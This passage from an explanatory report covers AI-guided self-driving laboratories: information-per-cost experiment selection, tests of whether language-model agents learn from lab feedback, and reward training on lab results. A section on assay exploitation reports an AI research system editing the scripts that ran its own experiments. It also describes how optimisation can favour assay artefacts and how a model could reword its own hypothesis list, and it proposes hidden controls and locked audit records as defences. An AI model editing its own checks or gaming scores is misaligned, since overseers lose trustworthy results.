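The weights *η*, *λ* and *κ* convert information, cost and risk into the same units as the benefit. Risk belongs in the formula because, as King points out, a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people.

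With a fixed budget, a simpler rule is to divide the expected information by the cost and start with the highest ratio. For a claim that is either true or false, a common measure of uncertainty is the entropy

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the claim is true. It equals one bit when *p* is 50% and zero when the answer is certain. The expected information from a test is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it.

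Suppose a full test of ABCA1 costs $3,000, detects 80% of real effects and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. If the claim has a 50% chance of being true, the test will be positive 42.5% of the time. A positive result raises the chance that the claim is true to 94%, and a negative result lowers it to 17%. On average, the test reduces entropy from 1 bit to 0.52 bits, an expected gain of 0.48 bits. A quick test might cost $500, detect 70% of real effects and give a false positive 30% of the time when there is no effect.

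| Test | Chance the claim is true beforehand | Expected information, in bits | Bits per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 50% | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Full | 50% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Full | 10% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Full | 97% | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The quick test gives the most information for the money, although it leaves much more doubt than the full test. Repeating the quick test would help only if its errors were independent. The 97% in the bottom row is the chance, from the earlier example, that a claim was true after an independent repeat. The money needed to test such a claim again in the same way would be better spent testing another hypothesis.

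A less informative test can be more useful. A claim with a 10% chance of leading to a treatment for blindness may deserve testing before a claim about yeast that is as likely to be true as false. The score accounts for this by including expected benefit, but people have to decide how much each outcome is worth.

In a search for the best recipe, the laboratory needs to estimate how much each candidate might improve on the current best. Bayesian optimisation, the most common method in self-driving laboratories, fits a statistical model to the results so far. For each untested recipe, the model gives a predicted result *μ* and an uncertainty *σ*. If the best result so far is *b* and *z* = (*μ* − *b*)/*σ*, the expected improvement is

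*EI* = (*μ* − *b*)Φ(*z*) + *σφ*(*z*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and *φ*(*z*) is the height of the normal curve at *z*. Suppose the best result is 100, recipe A has a prediction of 102 with an uncertainty of 2, and recipe B has a prediction of 98 with an uncertainty of 10. The expected improvement is 2.2 for A and 3.1 for B, because B has a better chance of a large gain even though it will probably be worse. If B costs twice as much to test, A offers more per dollar.

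A language model might not weigh its results this way. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, cite 2025 research in which language-model agents saw results that had been shuffled between experiments. The agents often chose the same next experiments anyway, so they were apparently not learning from the data. Hur and Lee therefore propose that the language model suggest promising regions and a statistical model take the results into account.

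### Cheap and expensive measurements of the same sample

A laboratory can also save money by measuring some samples less thoroughly. Hur and Lee propose an agent that predicts an expensive measurement from a cheap one. The agent accepts the prediction if its uncertainty is low and otherwise orders the expensive measurement.

Their examples come from 3D-printed metal. A hardness test, which presses a small point into the surface, is much quicker than pulling a sample apart to measure its tensile strength. Within one family of alloys, the two properties often rise and fall together. But hidden pores can make a sample snap early without affecting the dent, so hardness is a poor guide to tensile strength when pores are the main cause of failure. An agent could also combine an X-ray pattern, the metal's composition and a calculation of which crystal structures should form, and use the slower electron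 microscope only if the result is still unclear.

If the cheap measurement costs *c*, the expensive one costs *e* and the agent orders the expensive one for a share *q* of samples, the average cost per sample is *c* + *qe*. With *c* at $10, *e* at $200 and *q* at 30%, 100 samples cost $7,000 instead of $20,000. The saving is worthless if the agent is confidently wrong, so a laboratory should also send a random selection of the accepted samples for the expensive measurement. Hur and Lee are still building their laboratory and have yet to test its accuracy and cost.

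The Ginkgo work suggests that a cheap measurement can be good enough to discard thousands of poor candidates but useless for ranking the finalists. Smith and colleagues list six top recipes measured both in the robots' plates, the cheap method, and in the tubes filled by hand. The recipe with the highest plate yield, 0.78 grams per litre, came fifth of the six in tubes, while the one with the lowest, 0.29, tied for first. Six recipes is a small sample, though, and the plate readings for the best-yielding ones were very noisy.

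### How much well-chosen experiments save

Researchers use the acceleration factor to measure the benefit of letting software choose experiments. It is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number needed when software chooses them. In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 33 such factors from materials research, with a median of 6 and a range of 1.3 to 100.

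Only seven of the 33 come from physical experiments with both methods. The others use stored data or computer models, which are cheaper but leave out some of the difficulties of real experiments. The seven have a higher median, 18, but three of them come from one research group's work on a single type of plastic structure. The reference methods also differ. The median is 5 in the 19 cases that compare software with choosing experiments at random. Some of the other cases compare software with testing points on a regular grid or with another algorithm.

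Random choice is a weak baseline, since no competent chemist works that way. The list has only one direct comparison between Bayesian optimisation and people, a simulated search for the best temperature in which experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed 10. Adesiji and colleagues also describe a larger comparison with 50 chemists, using stored data on a reaction with ten adjustable features. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the software had overtaken them by the fifteenth. The software found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them. People seem to start with useful knowledge, while software is better at keeping track of many variables.

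The software's lead over random testing, measured by the best result each had found, was largest after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 30 to 60 experiments for three variables such as dose, exposure time and temperature. The lead later shrinks because random testing eventually finds good conditions too. In simulations, noise sharply increased the number of experiments needed in the most complicated cases, so it makes sense to fix a noisy assay before buying better software.

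An acceleration factor compares numbers of experiments, not weeks or dollars. If experiments take a tenth of a project's time, running one-sixth as many makes the whole project only about 1.1 times faster. The evidence also comes from searches for better materials, so it does not show how much time software could save in testing whether a drug such as ripasudil raises ABCA1.

### What automation leaves slow

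Some biological steps take as long with a robot as with a person. Adam could start 1,000 experiments in a day, but its yeast typically needed four days to grow. More incubators would let a laboratory test more strains at once, but would not make the yeast grow faster.

Materials can take longer to obtain than the experiment takes to run. In the cancer project, one group agreed to share a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but the legal agreement was still unfinished more than a year later. The replication team remade the plasmid at extra cost. Similarly, GPT-5 suggested enzymes that might make protein synthesis cheaper, but most were not for sale. Depositing cells and plasmids in public collections and agreeing on standard contracts in advance could save more time than using faster robots.

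Some measurements are slow too. Canty, Bennett and colleagues, in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, note that measuring a spectrum may take seconds, while finding out whether a material remains stable in air may take years. When a measurement is slow, the software has to propose several rounds of experiments before it has the results of the first. It can use a simulation or a faster measurement in the meantime, but both become less reliable as the search moves towards unfamiliar materials. The laboratory therefore has to keep checking them against new data.

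*Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery* gives an example of such a boundary. Its author's team designed 252 molecules for organic lasers and used calculations to pick 51. A self-driving laboratory could make, isolate and measure about 15 of them in a day, whereas one molecule can take days or weeks by hand. Two molecules emitted promising near-infrared light, and tests on thin films were encouraging. But the automated loop did not include building working lasers or testing how long they last, which would take many more experiments.

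Canty and colleagues also point out that when people describe a laboratory as running without people, they often don't count restocking and maintenance. A team planning an overnight run has to make sure that the tips, solvents and cells will last until morning, and that someone can come in if a machine stops. The hours people spend on this work belong in *l*, even if the robot does all the pipetting.

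## Returning results to the AI and keeping the check independent of it

When a test costs thousands of dollars, a laboratory will want the AI to learn as much as possible from the result. But the more closely the AI fits its proposals to one measurement, the less that measurement can show about whether the proposals are right.

### Three ways to use a result

Suppose an experiment gives an *R* (the ratio of ABCA1 RNA in treated cells to that in untreated cells) of 1.8 for ripasudil and 1.1 for another drug. The simplest way to return these results to a language model is for software to add a line of text for each one to the model's prompt. The model uses the whole history to propose the next drugs, and the cycle repeats. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same, so the results have no effect once they leave the prompt.

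A laboratory can also use the results to update a separate statistical model. Software describes each drug as a list of numbers, fits the model to predict *R* from those numbers, and applies it to untested drugs. A fixed rule, such as expected improvement, then picks which drugs to test next. A language model may still suggest candidates, but the statistical model determines how much each result changes the predictions.

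The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, with an experiment in place of the automatic check that scores mathematics or code. In one common method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same task, and software compares each attempt with the others in its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

where *r*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i*. If four proposed sets of drugs contain 1, 2, 2 and 3 that work, their values of *A* are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then makes choices like those in the last set more likely and choices like those in the first set less likely.

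Mistakes are easier to undo in some of these uses than in others. If a result is wrong because someone mislabelled a bottle, staff can delete it from the prompt or refit the statistical model without it. Removing its influence from trained weights usually means retraining the model from an earlier copy.

### The random-label test

A language model's output may not depend on the results in its prompt. In *BioDiscoveryAgent*, Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2024) reported that a language-model agent that chooses which genes to switch off in cells did 21% better on average than Bayesian optimisation. That advantage could have come from the results or from what the model had already learned about genes in training.

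Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether an agent was using its experimental results by shuffling them. After each round, they gave the agent a history in which each gene was paired with another gene's outcome. The history contained as many hits as before but no longer showed which genes had produced them, so an agent that uses the evidence should choose worse genes.

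They used five published datasets, each covering more than 18,000 genes. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, and software looked up the outcomes. The figures below are averages across the five datasets, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Hits with true results | Hits with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
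| Qwen 2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |

Random choice would find about 31 hits, so Claude's knowledge of biology was useful, but seeing the results did not improve its choices. Gupta and colleagues also tested agents on three datasets of molecular properties and again found no sensitivity to feedback. They conclude that classical statistical methods do better, although no single method did so on every dataset. A Gaussian process, the usual model in Bayesian optimisation, found 148 hits in one dataset where Claude found 59, but only 23 in another where Claude found 79.

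In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026), Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and got a different result. Their data came from images of stained cells in which researchers had switched off about 8,000 genes, one at a time. The agent had ten rounds of 100 genes each to find those that changed a given feature of the cells, such as texture. The averages cover ten features, with ten runs for each.

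| What Claude Sonnet 4.6 received | Hits |
|---|---|
| True results | 29.3 |
| No results | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | 18.4 |
| (Genes chosen at random, without the model) | 11.0 |

Shuffling removed the whole gain, so the agent was using the evidence. The previous version, Sonnet 4.5, found 21.8 hits with true results and 20.1 without, which was not a significant difference. About 45% of the genes it proposed were not in the collection, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6, and software replaced many of them with random picks. Sonnet 4.5 may have interpreted the results correctly but failed to act on them.

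However, the prompt also listed the most common opening letters in the names of successful genes. Genes for parts of the same protein complex often have similar names, so a short program that matched names might have found many of the same hits. Shuffling the results presumably scrambled this hint too, so the test cannot separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the model's use of earlier results.

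In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) withheld the results instead of shuffling them. They used 20 screens made with CRISPR, a tool that can switch off chosen genes. With results, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many hits as random choice, compared with 4.38 times as many without them. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 4.00 and 3.65. Newer models can therefore learn from results in a prompt, but in these screens they kept more than 90% of their performance without any. A laboratory can run the same test on its own stored data, paying only for the computing.

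### Choosing experiments that separate rival explanations

An agent can find many hits without identifying why they work. The ABCA1 plan therefore includes wells without beads. If ripasudil raises ABCA1 directly, *R* might be 1.6 with or without beads, but if it acts only through phagocytosis, *R* should be 1.0 without them.

Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, built a system that looks for such experiments automatically.

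1. A small language model writes many candidate explanations, and software sorts them into families.
2. A larger model names a leading explanation, some alternatives and the conditions worth testing.
3. Software picks the experiment for which the predictions differ most.
4. It refits the candidates to all the data, then repeats the fit on random resamples to see whether the same explanation keeps winning.
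5. Once one explanation is stable, the system switches to experiments that make its numbers more precise.

Kabra and colleagues tested it on simulated problems with a fixed number of experiments. The physics problems used altered laws so that a model could not answer from memory.

| Task | Exact law or network found | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Physics laws | 67.6% | 24.5% |
| Enzyme reactions | 35.1% | 31.6% |
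| Gene networks | 31.1% | 6.7% |

The physics results show that a good fit can be misleading. PySR, a program that searches for equations, met the standard for numerical accuracy in 75% of the tasks but found the right law in only 24%. The advantage on enzymes was small, and on the easiest enzyme tasks a Bayesian method did better, scoring 78% against 56%. That method failed on all the hard tasks, probably because their mechanisms were not on its list of standard ones.

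These simulated experiments had no noise. In a real laboratory, a difference between two predictions is useful only if it is large compared with the noise. The system also cannot test an explanation that nobody has put on the list. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) cites evidence that software guided by a wrong model can keep sampling conditions that are informative only under that model. Adam had a similar limitation with YIL033C, because its model of metabolism left out regulation. Running a few experiments under randomly chosen conditions would give the laboratory some chance of discovering that none of its explanations fit.

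### How much of the Ginkgo improvement came from GPT-5

Improvement from round to round may not be due to the AI. Between the third and fourth rounds of the Ginkgo work, staff improved the DNA, the lysate and GPT-5's tools and data, and gave GPT-5 the preprint describing the benchmark recipe. Smith and colleagues attribute the jump in performance that followed to all these changes together.

Some evidence favours GPT-5. Before it received the preprint, it had suggested several ingredients important to the benchmark's low cost, including ribose and cheaper forms of RNA's building blocks.

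But part of the saving came from amounts that GPT-5 could not change. Lysate and DNA accounted for over 90% of the benchmark's cost, and Ginkgo's standard protocol used 25% lysate instead of 30%, and 5 nanomolar DNA instead of 8.7. If the published reagent cost of $26 per gram is for the $422 recipe, lysate and DNA cost about $1,204 per litre in that recipe and $1,532 in the benchmark. With the benchmark's yield and other ingredients unchanged, that difference would cut the cost from $698 to about $562 per gram, which is about half of the total saving. Using less lysate and DNA could have reduced the yield, but the yield rose by 27%. The published data do not show how much of that increase came from GPT-5's recipes and how much from the better lysate and DNA.

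Extra comparison groups, or arms, could have answered this. Each would use the same lysate, DNA and number of wells as the main experiment.

| Comparison arm | What the difference from the full system would show |
|---|---|
| The benchmark recipe | The gain from new recipes, apart from better materials |
| Random recipes within the permitted volumes | The value of choosing well, apart from testing thousands of mixtures |
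| Bayesian optimisation | The advantage of a language model over standard software |
| Specialists with the same data and budget | The advantage over people |
| GPT-5 with shuffled results | The value of the laboratory's feedback |
| GPT-5 without the preprint | The value of the new literature |

The paper's main text reports none of these arms. Between rounds, Smith and colleagues changed how they scored GPT-5's designs, but other conditions changed too, and they say they could not establish whether the first scoring method picked better designs.

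Zeng and Luo (2026) used such arms in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* Their data were stored measurements of mutated proteins from 36 datasets. They started with 96 measurements and added 96 in each of six rounds. Claude Opus 5 could change the settings of a statistical model and the rule for choosing which proteins to measure next. The main test was how well the statistical model ranked proteins it had not been trained on.

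Opus 5 with full control did no better at this than a program that changed the settings at random. It found more of the best proteins, scoring 0.39 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it also scored 0.39 when it gave advice only in the first round, so there was no sign that repeated feedback helped. Its changes to the statistical model improved the ranking when software chose the proteins at random. Zeng and Luo treat this result as exploratory, and the confidence intervals do not rule out small benefits. Without the separate arms, a reader might have credited the whole improvement to an AI learning from experiments.

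*Agentic supervision of iterative assay design in high-throughput regulatory genomics* describes an agent whose designs did better than a set of human-designed strategies, though the measurements came from a simulation.

### Training on laboratory outcomes

Showing results to a model helps it with one project, but training it on many projects might make it better at choosing experiments in general. To try this, Edwards and colleagues at the biotechnology company Genentech trained models on 1,349 CRISPR screens from before 2021 and tested them on 20 later screens.

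Their main model, AssayFormer, is a neural network that reads a description of the screen and the results so far, then scores every gene. They first trained it to predict hits from partial results, then used GRPO to train it on whole projects of ten rounds with 100 genes each. The reward counted only the hits beyond those that a version without access to the results would have found, so the model had to use the results to earn a high reward. On the 20 new screens, this second stage raised the number of hits from 3.83 to 4.83 times that of random choice. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the genes for the first three rounds and AssayFormer chose the rest, the figure rose to 5.67. Together, the two models found about 28% of the hits after testing 5% of the genes.

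Edwards and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen3.6-27B. Its performance began at 2.65 times that of random choice, rose to 3.56 times after it imitated recorded runs by a stronger model, and reached 3.69 times after training with rewards. Seven-eighths of the gain came from imitation.

All of this training used stored results. Software could look up the result for any gene the model chose, so the model could repeat a project many times without using any cells. A live laboratory would have to pay for every attempt. One attempt at each of the 1,349 screens, with 1,000 genes per attempt, needs about 1.35 million results. At Ginkgo's average of 160 mixtures a day, these would take 23 years. GRPO needs several attempts at each task, and eight attempts would take about 185 years. The comparison is rough, because a laboratory can test thousands of genes together in one pooled screen.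 Even so, few laboratories could supply enough rewards for this kind of training.

Smith and colleagues say that their laboratory produced enough data to support reinforcement learning, but they do not describe training GPT-5 on the data. Nearly all of the 36,000 mixtures were attempts to make the same protein, so a model trained on them might learn a great deal about that reaction and little about choosing experiments elsewhere. In the CRISPR work, performance more than doubled as the number of training screens grew and showed no clear sign of levelling off. Making the model almost 40 times larger added little, so the variety of past experiments seems to matter more than the size of the model.

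Developers can work around the shortage by using archived results. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026) uses records of past interventions on living systems to train an AI to carry out instructions written in words, because each new example would require an experiment. Developers can also replace the experiment with a prediction. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does this for computing experiments, where checking each proposal would require training another model. A separate model uses earlier records to predict each proposal's gain, and that prediction becomes the reward. Each reward then takes much less computation, but training may favour proposals that the predictor overrates.

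### When a search exploits the assay

An assay can have the same weakness as a predictor. A simple way to describe a reading is

*y* = *t* + *a* + *e*

where *t* is the true effect, *a* is any distortion by the assay and *e* is chance error. A search for the highest *y* favours candidates that are high in any of the three. A fresh retest removes the bias from *e*, but *a* appears again each time the laboratory uses the same assay.

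Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 drugs for their effect on ABCA1. Ten raise it by half, so *R* is 1.5. Another ten don't affect ABCA1 but halve the RNA of the reference gene, so *R* is 2. If the other drugs do nothing and noise is low, the ten highest-scoring drugs are all false positives. An AI that receives these scores will propose more drugs like those ten, and a model trained on the scores will favour such drugs in later projects. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the AI is only raising the score it was given.

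A high score on the CRISPR benchmark doesn't always mean that a method found useful hits. One simple method ignored the new results and chose the genes that had most often been hits in the past. It found 2.87 times as many hits as random choice, but 99% of them were genes that most cells need to survive. Switching off such a gene makes cells sick and can change many measurements, so a hit often reveals little about the process under study. These genes made up 19% of the hits with random choice, compared with 31% for Qwen3.6-27B before its training and 38% afterwards. The increase after training is modest and some of these genes may be relevant, but a score that counts only hits cannot distinguish useful ones from generic ones.

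In the Ginkgo assay, a reagent that made each protein molecule glow more strongly would make a recipe look better than it was. The wells of purified protein would not have revealed this because they contained none of GPT-5's reagents. Smith and colleagues report no sign of such an effect, and they diluted the wells before the final reading, which would weaken any effect of this kind. Weighing purified protein from the winning recipe would be a more direct check.

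An experiment's software can be another weak point. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how The AI Scientist, a system that does machine learning research, changed the scripts that ran its own experiments in a test environment with a time limit on each run. An agent with similar access to a laboratory's files could change the rule for discarding wells, even if only to fix an apparent fault.

### Separating the proposer from the checker

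A laboratory can reduce these risks by limiting what the AI sees and controls. It can start with hidden controls, which are wells whose contents only the checkers know. For ABCA1, some coded samples would contain only solvent, some Y-27632, and some a compound known to lower expression of the reference gene without affecting ABCA1. If the AI's analysis reports a rise in the last group, it is mistaking the drop in the reference gene for a rise in ABCA1. If an analysis wrongly finds an effect in 10% of solvent-only samples, 20 independent samples have an 88% chance of exposing at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰), while five have only a 41% chance.

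Ginkgo's controls were no longer hidden from GPT-5 once it began to receive their readings, although the readings could help it account for bad plates. A laboratory can keep two sets of controls, one to guide the AI and another, hidden from the AI, to check it.

The second safeguard is an assay whose results the AI never sees. The laboratory could return *R* to the AI after each round and separately measure the ABCA1 protein in a random sample of the drugs the AI proposed. If *R* keeps rising while the protein stays flat, the search may be exploiting the first assay. It could also have found drugs that raise the RNA without raising the protein, so the laboratory should count the RNA molecules directly before deciding. The protein results have to stay hidden until the project ends, because even telling the AI which drugs passed would let it select for the second assay as well. Zeng and Luo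 similarly sealed a quarter of the proteins in each dataset and never returned the scores for those proteins to Opus 5.

Keeping the check independent means withholding some measurements from the AI, which then can't use them to choose the next experiment. In a round of 96 wells, reserving a quarter for the check leaves the AI 72 to learn from. A laboratory could reserve fewer wells in early rounds, when it is only discarding poor candidates, and more when it is about to announce a result.

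The analysis also needs to be separate from the AI that made the proposal. Robin both proposed ripasudil and estimated its effect, and its estimate was far higher than the human estimate. People or software with no part in the proposal should write the analysis code before the run and apply it to samples labeled only by code number. Using another copy of the same language model is a weaker precaution, since both copies may make the same mistake.

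Finally, the AI should be able to read the laboratory's audit record but not edit it. Instruments should write their raw data straight to the record, which should also include the AI's predictions and when it made them. In one of the agents that Wainrib and colleagues tested, the language model kept a list of hypotheses with its confidence in each, and replaced the whole list every round. That agent found the most hits, 31.4 on average, so the list may well be useful for choosing genes. But a model that rewrites its own list can drop a failed hypothesis or reword it to fit the data. Saving a locked copy of the list before each run would let anyone count how many of the original predictions came true.

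## Deciding which scientific questions experiments can settle, and how soon

A locked list of predictions is useful only once results come in, and how long that takes depends on the question. A robot can measure a reaction's yield within minutes, but finding out whether a drug preserves older people's sight takes years.

### From reaction yields to public health

The table below ranks seven kinds of claim, roughly from quickest to slowest to check. The time for a yield comes from the droplet reactor at NC State, and the time for a material comes from the A-Lab. The cost of a full cell replication is the Reproducibility Project's average, which also covers some animal work. For clinical benefit, Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median pivotal trial, the kind regulators rely on to approve a drug, cost $19 million. The last row draws on the Women's Health Initiative, whose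 trial of hormone pills followed 16,608 women for more than five years and cost about $260 million. The costs for proteins and animals are order-of-magnitude estimates, not published averages.

| Claim | Time to a result | Cost | What can blur the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reaction gives a certain yield | Minutes to a day | Tens to hundreds of dollars | Impurities |
| A recipe makes a certain material | Hours to days | No reliable figure | Several compounds may fit the same X-ray pattern |
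| A protein has a stated function | Days to weeks | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Indirect effects, or a related protein that compensates |
| A drug changes how cells behave | Days for a run, months with repeats | Thousands of dollars a run, $53,000 for a full replication | The choice of cells and assay |
| A treatment works in animals | Weeks to two years | Thousands to millions of dollars | Differences between species |
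| A treatment helps patients | One to several years per trial | About $19 million for a pivotal trial | Who enrolled, and which outcome the trial measured |
| A treatment improves health across a population | Five years to decades | Hundreds of millions of dollars | People who stop treatment, and other changes in their lives |

A slow experiment can give a clearer answer than a fast one. The A-Lab could test a recipe in less than a day, but its results were corrected 26 months after publication, and chemists still disagreed about some of the powders. The hormone trial took years but gave a fairly clear answer. Observational studies had suggested that the pills protected the heart, but the trial found more heart disease among the women who took them.

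### Ripasudil from the dish to the patient

Suppose the ABCA1 experiment passes every check, two other laboratories repeat it, and *R* is 1.8. Biologists could then accept that ripasudil raises ABCA1 RNA in ARPE-19 cells within a few hours. They could also accept that it increases the amount of the pump and the cholesterol leaving the cells, if further assays show this. But cells that have spent a few days in a dish lack the fatty deposits that build up under such cells over years in a person with dry macular degeneration.

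The drug also has to reach the retinal pigment epithelium, at the back of the eye. People with glaucoma take ripasudil as eye drops, which act near the front by helping fluid drain out. A result in a dish doesn't show whether drops would deliver 10 micromolar to the back. If doctors had to inject the drug instead, much of the safety record from drops would no longer apply.

Animal tests could show where the drug goes and whether it does harm, but mice have no macula, so they are a poor guide to whether it would slow this disease. A 2024 review by Benjamin Ineichen and colleagues looked at 367 treatments that had been tested in animals. Half reached a study in people and 5% won regulatory approval, typically about ten years after the animal work. Some of the other 95% were still in testing, and companies also drop drugs for lack of money, so these treatments did not all fail.

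A trial in patients would then need an outcome to measure. That choice can affect whether a drug is approved, as it did for pegcetacoplan, an injected drug for the advanced form of dry macular degeneration. Its two main trials enrolled 1,258 patients and ran for two years. The drug slowed the growth of the dead patches in the retina by roughly a fifth, but treated patients did no better on the main tests of vision. US regulators approved it in 2023. European regulators refused, saying that slower growth had not led to a benefit that mattered to patients.

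ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, from a Washington think tank, makes the general point that any candidate from a system like Robin still has to go through rigorous trials. An analysis by the trade group BIO of drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 gives a sense of the odds. About 29% of programmes passed phase II, where researchers first look seriously for a benefit, 58% of the rest passed phase III, and regulators approved 91% of the applications that followed. If ripasudil could start at phase II because doctors already use it, average odds would give it a chance of

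0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 15%

That is probably generous, because most of the drugs in the analysis entered phase II with more evidence than a few cell assays.

### What an experiment cannot decide

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* proposes that every scientific output should state both the claim its evidence supports and the stronger claim the evidence does not support. For a drug suggested by a system like Robin, the supported claim is that the drug worked under the reported assay conditions, not that it is a validated treatment or that its mechanism is established. For a self-driving laboratory, the supported claim is that it made a target by stated criteria, not that the target is new. Stating both claims would have been useful for the A-Lab, but the proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that the practice reduces overstatement.

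Experiments can provide facts that help people decide whether a question matters, such as how many people lose their sight and how quickly. They cannot settle how much it is worth to slow that loss slightly, which is roughly what the American and European regulators disagreed about. In *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) write that existing AI systems for science do not decide which question matters or whether a result closes a gap in knowledge. They are promoting their own system, which is meant to help with this but leaves people responsible for the goals and final conclusions.

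An explanation is easier to test than a value, but experiments can only compare it with rivals that someone has thought of, as with Adam's glutaminase hypothesis. If ripasudil helps cells export lipid by raising ABCA1, the benefit should disappear in cells that lack the gene, and raising ABCA1 another way should reproduce it. Passing both tests would be good evidence for the mechanism, but neither would show whether the drug also acts on the retina in another way that matters more.

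Whether a finding is new depends on what other people already knew, which no assay can measure. A dispute in September 2026 showed how hard it can be to establish this by other means.

### The enzyme system credited to Claude

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Researchers there had asked Claude agents to search DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), 949 agent sessions worked for 21.5 hours across 1.94 billion groups of proteins. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and chose 20 to examine more closely.

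In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a row of short DNA repeats beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for a protein of unknown function. Anthropic named the arrangement ART. It resembles the bacterial defence system from which scientists developed CRISPR gene editing. In its preprint, Anthropic credits a 2021 study of a virus called MarsHill with identifying the reverse transcriptase and proposing an associated RNA, but says the study described neither the repeats nor the partner gene.

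Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. As Zimmer reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, and a 2023 patent filing names him as a co-inventor. He says his group had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told Zimmer that many people in the field knew about these systems.

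Mestre had also shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes with Claude, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

The announcement and the dispute involve several claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

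| Claim | What would settle it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats exist | Reading the published DNA | Anyone can check |
| The virus makes RNA from them | RNA measurements from infected bacteria | Anthropic's agents and Mestre's group both found it, in the same 2022 data |
| The system has a certain function | Laboratory experiments | Unknown; Anthropic says early tests suggest it may be programmable |
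| Nobody had found it before | Publications, patents and dated private records | New to the literature as far as Anthropic knows, but apparently not to Mestre's group |
| Claude found it without Mestre's work | Training records, or a test with an older model | Anthropic says so; outsiders cannot check |

In a test that bears on the last row, Anthropic gave seven of its models the relevant DNA and asked them to describe the system. The four most capable spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts when the DNA was in the prompt. When the same DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, often because it never read a long enough stretch. A capable model can therefore spot the repeats when it looks at the right piece of DNA, but the test does not show why the agents picked that piece from more than 200,000 candidates. A better test would repeat the whole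 search with a model trained before Mestre shared anything. Anthropic would have to publish the prompts, which it had not done when Zimmer wrote.

The question of function will probably take longest to settle. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. The history of CRISPR supports this. Japanese researchers reported its repeats in 1987, experiments showed in 2007 that it protects bacteria from viruses, and its use as a programmable cutting tool followed in 2012. In remarks that Anthropic released, Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called finding the new repeats "genuinely intriguing", which seems fair given that nobody knows their purpose.

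### The dispute about pace

The best-known optimistic forecast is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He predicted that, with AI, biology and medicine would make as much progress in 5 to 10 years as human biologists would otherwise have made in the next 50 to 100. The 5 to 10 years start once "powerful AI" exists, by which he meant systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and can both analyse data and direct experiments. He thought such systems could exist as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

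Amodei accepted that cells and animals limit how fast experiments can go, and that some experiments must be done in sequence. But he argued that a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR editing, drive much of the progress in biology, and that many of these could have come years earlier if more talented people had been looking for them. He expected AI to run many lines of work in parallel, invent better instruments and find drugs with larger effects, which are easier to test.

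Niko McCarty, a science writer, replied in *Levers for Biological Progress* that reaching this pace would require much faster experiments and better data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that if an AI can learn something only by testing it on people, the expense and possible harm of those tests limit how fast it learns.

Drug development shows how much the clinical stage adds to the total time. According to ITIF, drugs have historically taken five to six years to reach clinical trials, and the consultancy BCG and the Wellcome Trust projected in 2023 that AI could cut the time and cost of this preclinical stage by 25 to 50%. BIO's analysis found that drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from phase I to approval. If the preclinical stage takes 5.5 years, the projected saving would shorten the total from 16 years to between 13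 and 15. A tenfold speed-up would cut the total to about 19 months.

Larger effects would help with the size of trials. To compare two groups with the usual 80% power, researchers need roughly

*n* = 16 / (Δ/σ)²

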